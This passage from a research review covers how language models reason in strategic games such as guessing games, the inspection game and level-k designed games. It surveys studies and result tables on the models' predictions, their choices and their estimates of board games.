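Georgousis and colleagues also swapped the labels, so that scissors beats rock and rock beats paper, and in another version changed both the labels and the payoffs. They found that models had trouble adapting to changed incentives and structures. Their games last many rounds, and some of the players write out their reasoning, so the finding isn't specific to direct answers.

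The natural way to vary the guessing game is to change the multiplier. With one half in place of two thirds, levels 1 and 2 become 25 and 12.5, and a model that still answers 33 or 22 is reciting answers from the two-thirds version. An answer of 0 doesn't distinguish reciting from reasoning, since 0 is the equilibrium for both multipliers. A multiplier above 1 is a better test, because repeated reasoning then pushes guesses up towards 100.

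A language model that computes its answer should also make the same choice when a game's description changes but its payoffs don't. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested this by writing many such descriptions for each of seven one-shot tasks, including guessing games and matrix games. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict a language model's choices from the payoffs, then tested it on a description it hadn't seen. Its predictions were often noticeably worse than those of a statistical model fitted directly to the new description. This happened when the language models answered directly. Letting them reason first helped on average, but not in every case. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, did better. Most of the language models were small, so larger ones may be more consistent.

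Varying the opponent is another control, but it works only if the best reply also changes. Georgousis and colleagues had models play the prisoner's dilemma against a program that alternates between defecting and cooperating, and took scores in the mid-50s to low 60s as a sign that the models had recognized the pattern. But under their payoffs, a player can score 8 × 2 + 8 × 6 = 64 against this program by defecting in all 16 rounds, without noticing any pattern. Defecting is the better choice in each round whatever the opponent does, so cooperating can be worthwhile only against an opponent that reacts to the player's choices.

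### Predicting well and choosing badly

A model can choose poorly because it predicts its opponent badly or because it fails to act on a good prediction. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, argue for separately measuring a model's beliefs, its evaluation of actions and its final choice. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, took a similar approach by looking inside the models.

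Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played 2×2 games with random payoffs against opponents who chose A with a fixed probability. The prompt contained the payoffs and all earlier rounds, and the model had to answer with only one letter. Probes on the models' activations estimated the opponent's probabilities more accurately than the models did when asked in words.

The models made poor use of this information. Playing the best reply to the decoded estimate would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's own choices closed only about a third of the gap between random and perfect play. Part of the problem was a preference for certain action letters. Adding the decoded estimate to the prompt changed the models' choices a lot but didn't reliably improve them.

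The probe results for fixed opponents are weak evidence that the models knew what the opponent would do. A good estimate in that setting is little more than a count of past choices, and a simple predictor working from the text of the prompt did almost as well as the probes. Stronger evidence comes from zero-sum games with no earlier rounds, where probes could partly recover the equilibrium mix and a simple predictor working from the payoffs could not. The models had apparently done some of the calculation. This resembles the chess puzzles in which a Leela network favours the winning move in a middle layer and then plays another, although nobody has traced where the language models lose the information.

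In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. A predictable employee does badly because the employer can adjust. The models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tracked their choices and allowed for how its own choices would influence theirs. In one of the two conditions, the models had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

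| Model | Average payoff, direct choice | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | about chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |

People averaged about 27. GPT-5, which reasoned before each choice and so serves only as a comparison, averaged 26.6.

Sohail and colleagues credit the gain to better prediction of the opponent. The last column casts doubt on this for two of the three models, since Gemini's predictions were worse than a coin flip and its payoff still rose by more than half. A likelier explanation is that predicting first broke a rigid habit. When choosing directly, DeepSeek chose to work in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, and both hardly ever switched. When they predicted first, they switched in 39% and 70% of rounds, respectively, compared with 46% for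 people.

The researchers also set the temperature of these models to 0, so each always gave its most probable answer. A model with a sensible 60–40 mix would then have played the same action whenever it was given the same prompt. Some of the rigidity may come from this setting.

In a second game, rock-paper-scissors with the actions renamed J, Q and Z, DeepSeek did worse against opponents that reasoned more levels deep. Predicting first reduced that decline but did not improve its overall score. GPT-5, again with reasoning, did better against the deeper opponents.

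### Why one choice reveals so little

A single choice of A is consistent with Row playing A always, half of the time or one time in ten. Even a hundred choices would give Row's probability of playing A only to within about ten percentage points either way. Payoffs don't help when Column plays its equilibrium mix of 25–75, because both of Row's actions then earn 0.75 and every strategy scores the same.

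Language models have an advantage over people as subjects here because a researcher can read an open model's probabilities for "A" and "B" directly, as with chess moves. Nie and colleagues instead asked for these probabilities in writing, which gives the numbers at once but doesn't show that the model would follow them when choosing.

Reasoning levels have a similar problem, because different levels can lead to the same action. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players dividing a set of items. If a level-0 player claims some of them, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player. Even if a game separates the levels, a player's choice only shows which level it fits. In the guessing game, a guess of 22 could come from two steps of reasoning,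 from memory or from luck. Experiments with people sometimes collect more than the choice. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) infers levels from the messages that players write to persuade a teammate.

Zhang and Sarkar built games in which each level of reasoning, up to nine or ten, has its own action. In one, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player gets a bonus of 24 for requesting 2 less than the other player, or 8 for requesting 1 less. Level 0 requests 70, level 1 requests 68, level 2 requests 66, and so on. In another game, five players sit in a ring, and the correct actions from level 0 upward are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that only subtracts 3 each time goes wrong at level 4.

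The four models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two smaller open models, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models could reason before answering, so their results are an upper reference point for one-step play. Each range runs from the weakest to the strongest of the four.

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
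| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Splitting 20 points | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game when told the opponent's level, mostly because it stopped one step short against higher-level opponents. Its individual best replies were nearly always right. When the models had to infer the level from past choices, accuracy fell sharply in two of the games. So even with written reasoning, these models find it much easier to carry out a stated number of steps than to work out how many steps the opponent takes. The experiment sets the level, so it doesn't measure how deeply a model reasons on its own.

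### Judging games nobody has played

A model can also assess a whole game without playing it. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate each side's chances in the 121 board games for which people had earlier made the same estimates. For 78 of the games, they again compared the estimates with the result of perfect play.

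| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 40% |

The figures are the share of variation in the correct results that the estimates account for. People reached 62%. A program that simulated games with random moves reached 39%, which was higher than any score for direct answers. Models trained to reason at length scored from 43% for DeepSeek-R1 to 82% for GPT-5.

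The models' direct answers were also more like each other than like people's, even when the models came from different companies. Collins and colleagues suggest that the models had learned similar assumptions about what makes a game fair from similar training text. All three models are now old, and newer ones may give better direct answers. Tests such as *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026), which generates new two-player games on demand, would be a good way to find out, provided the models also have to answer without writing anything first.
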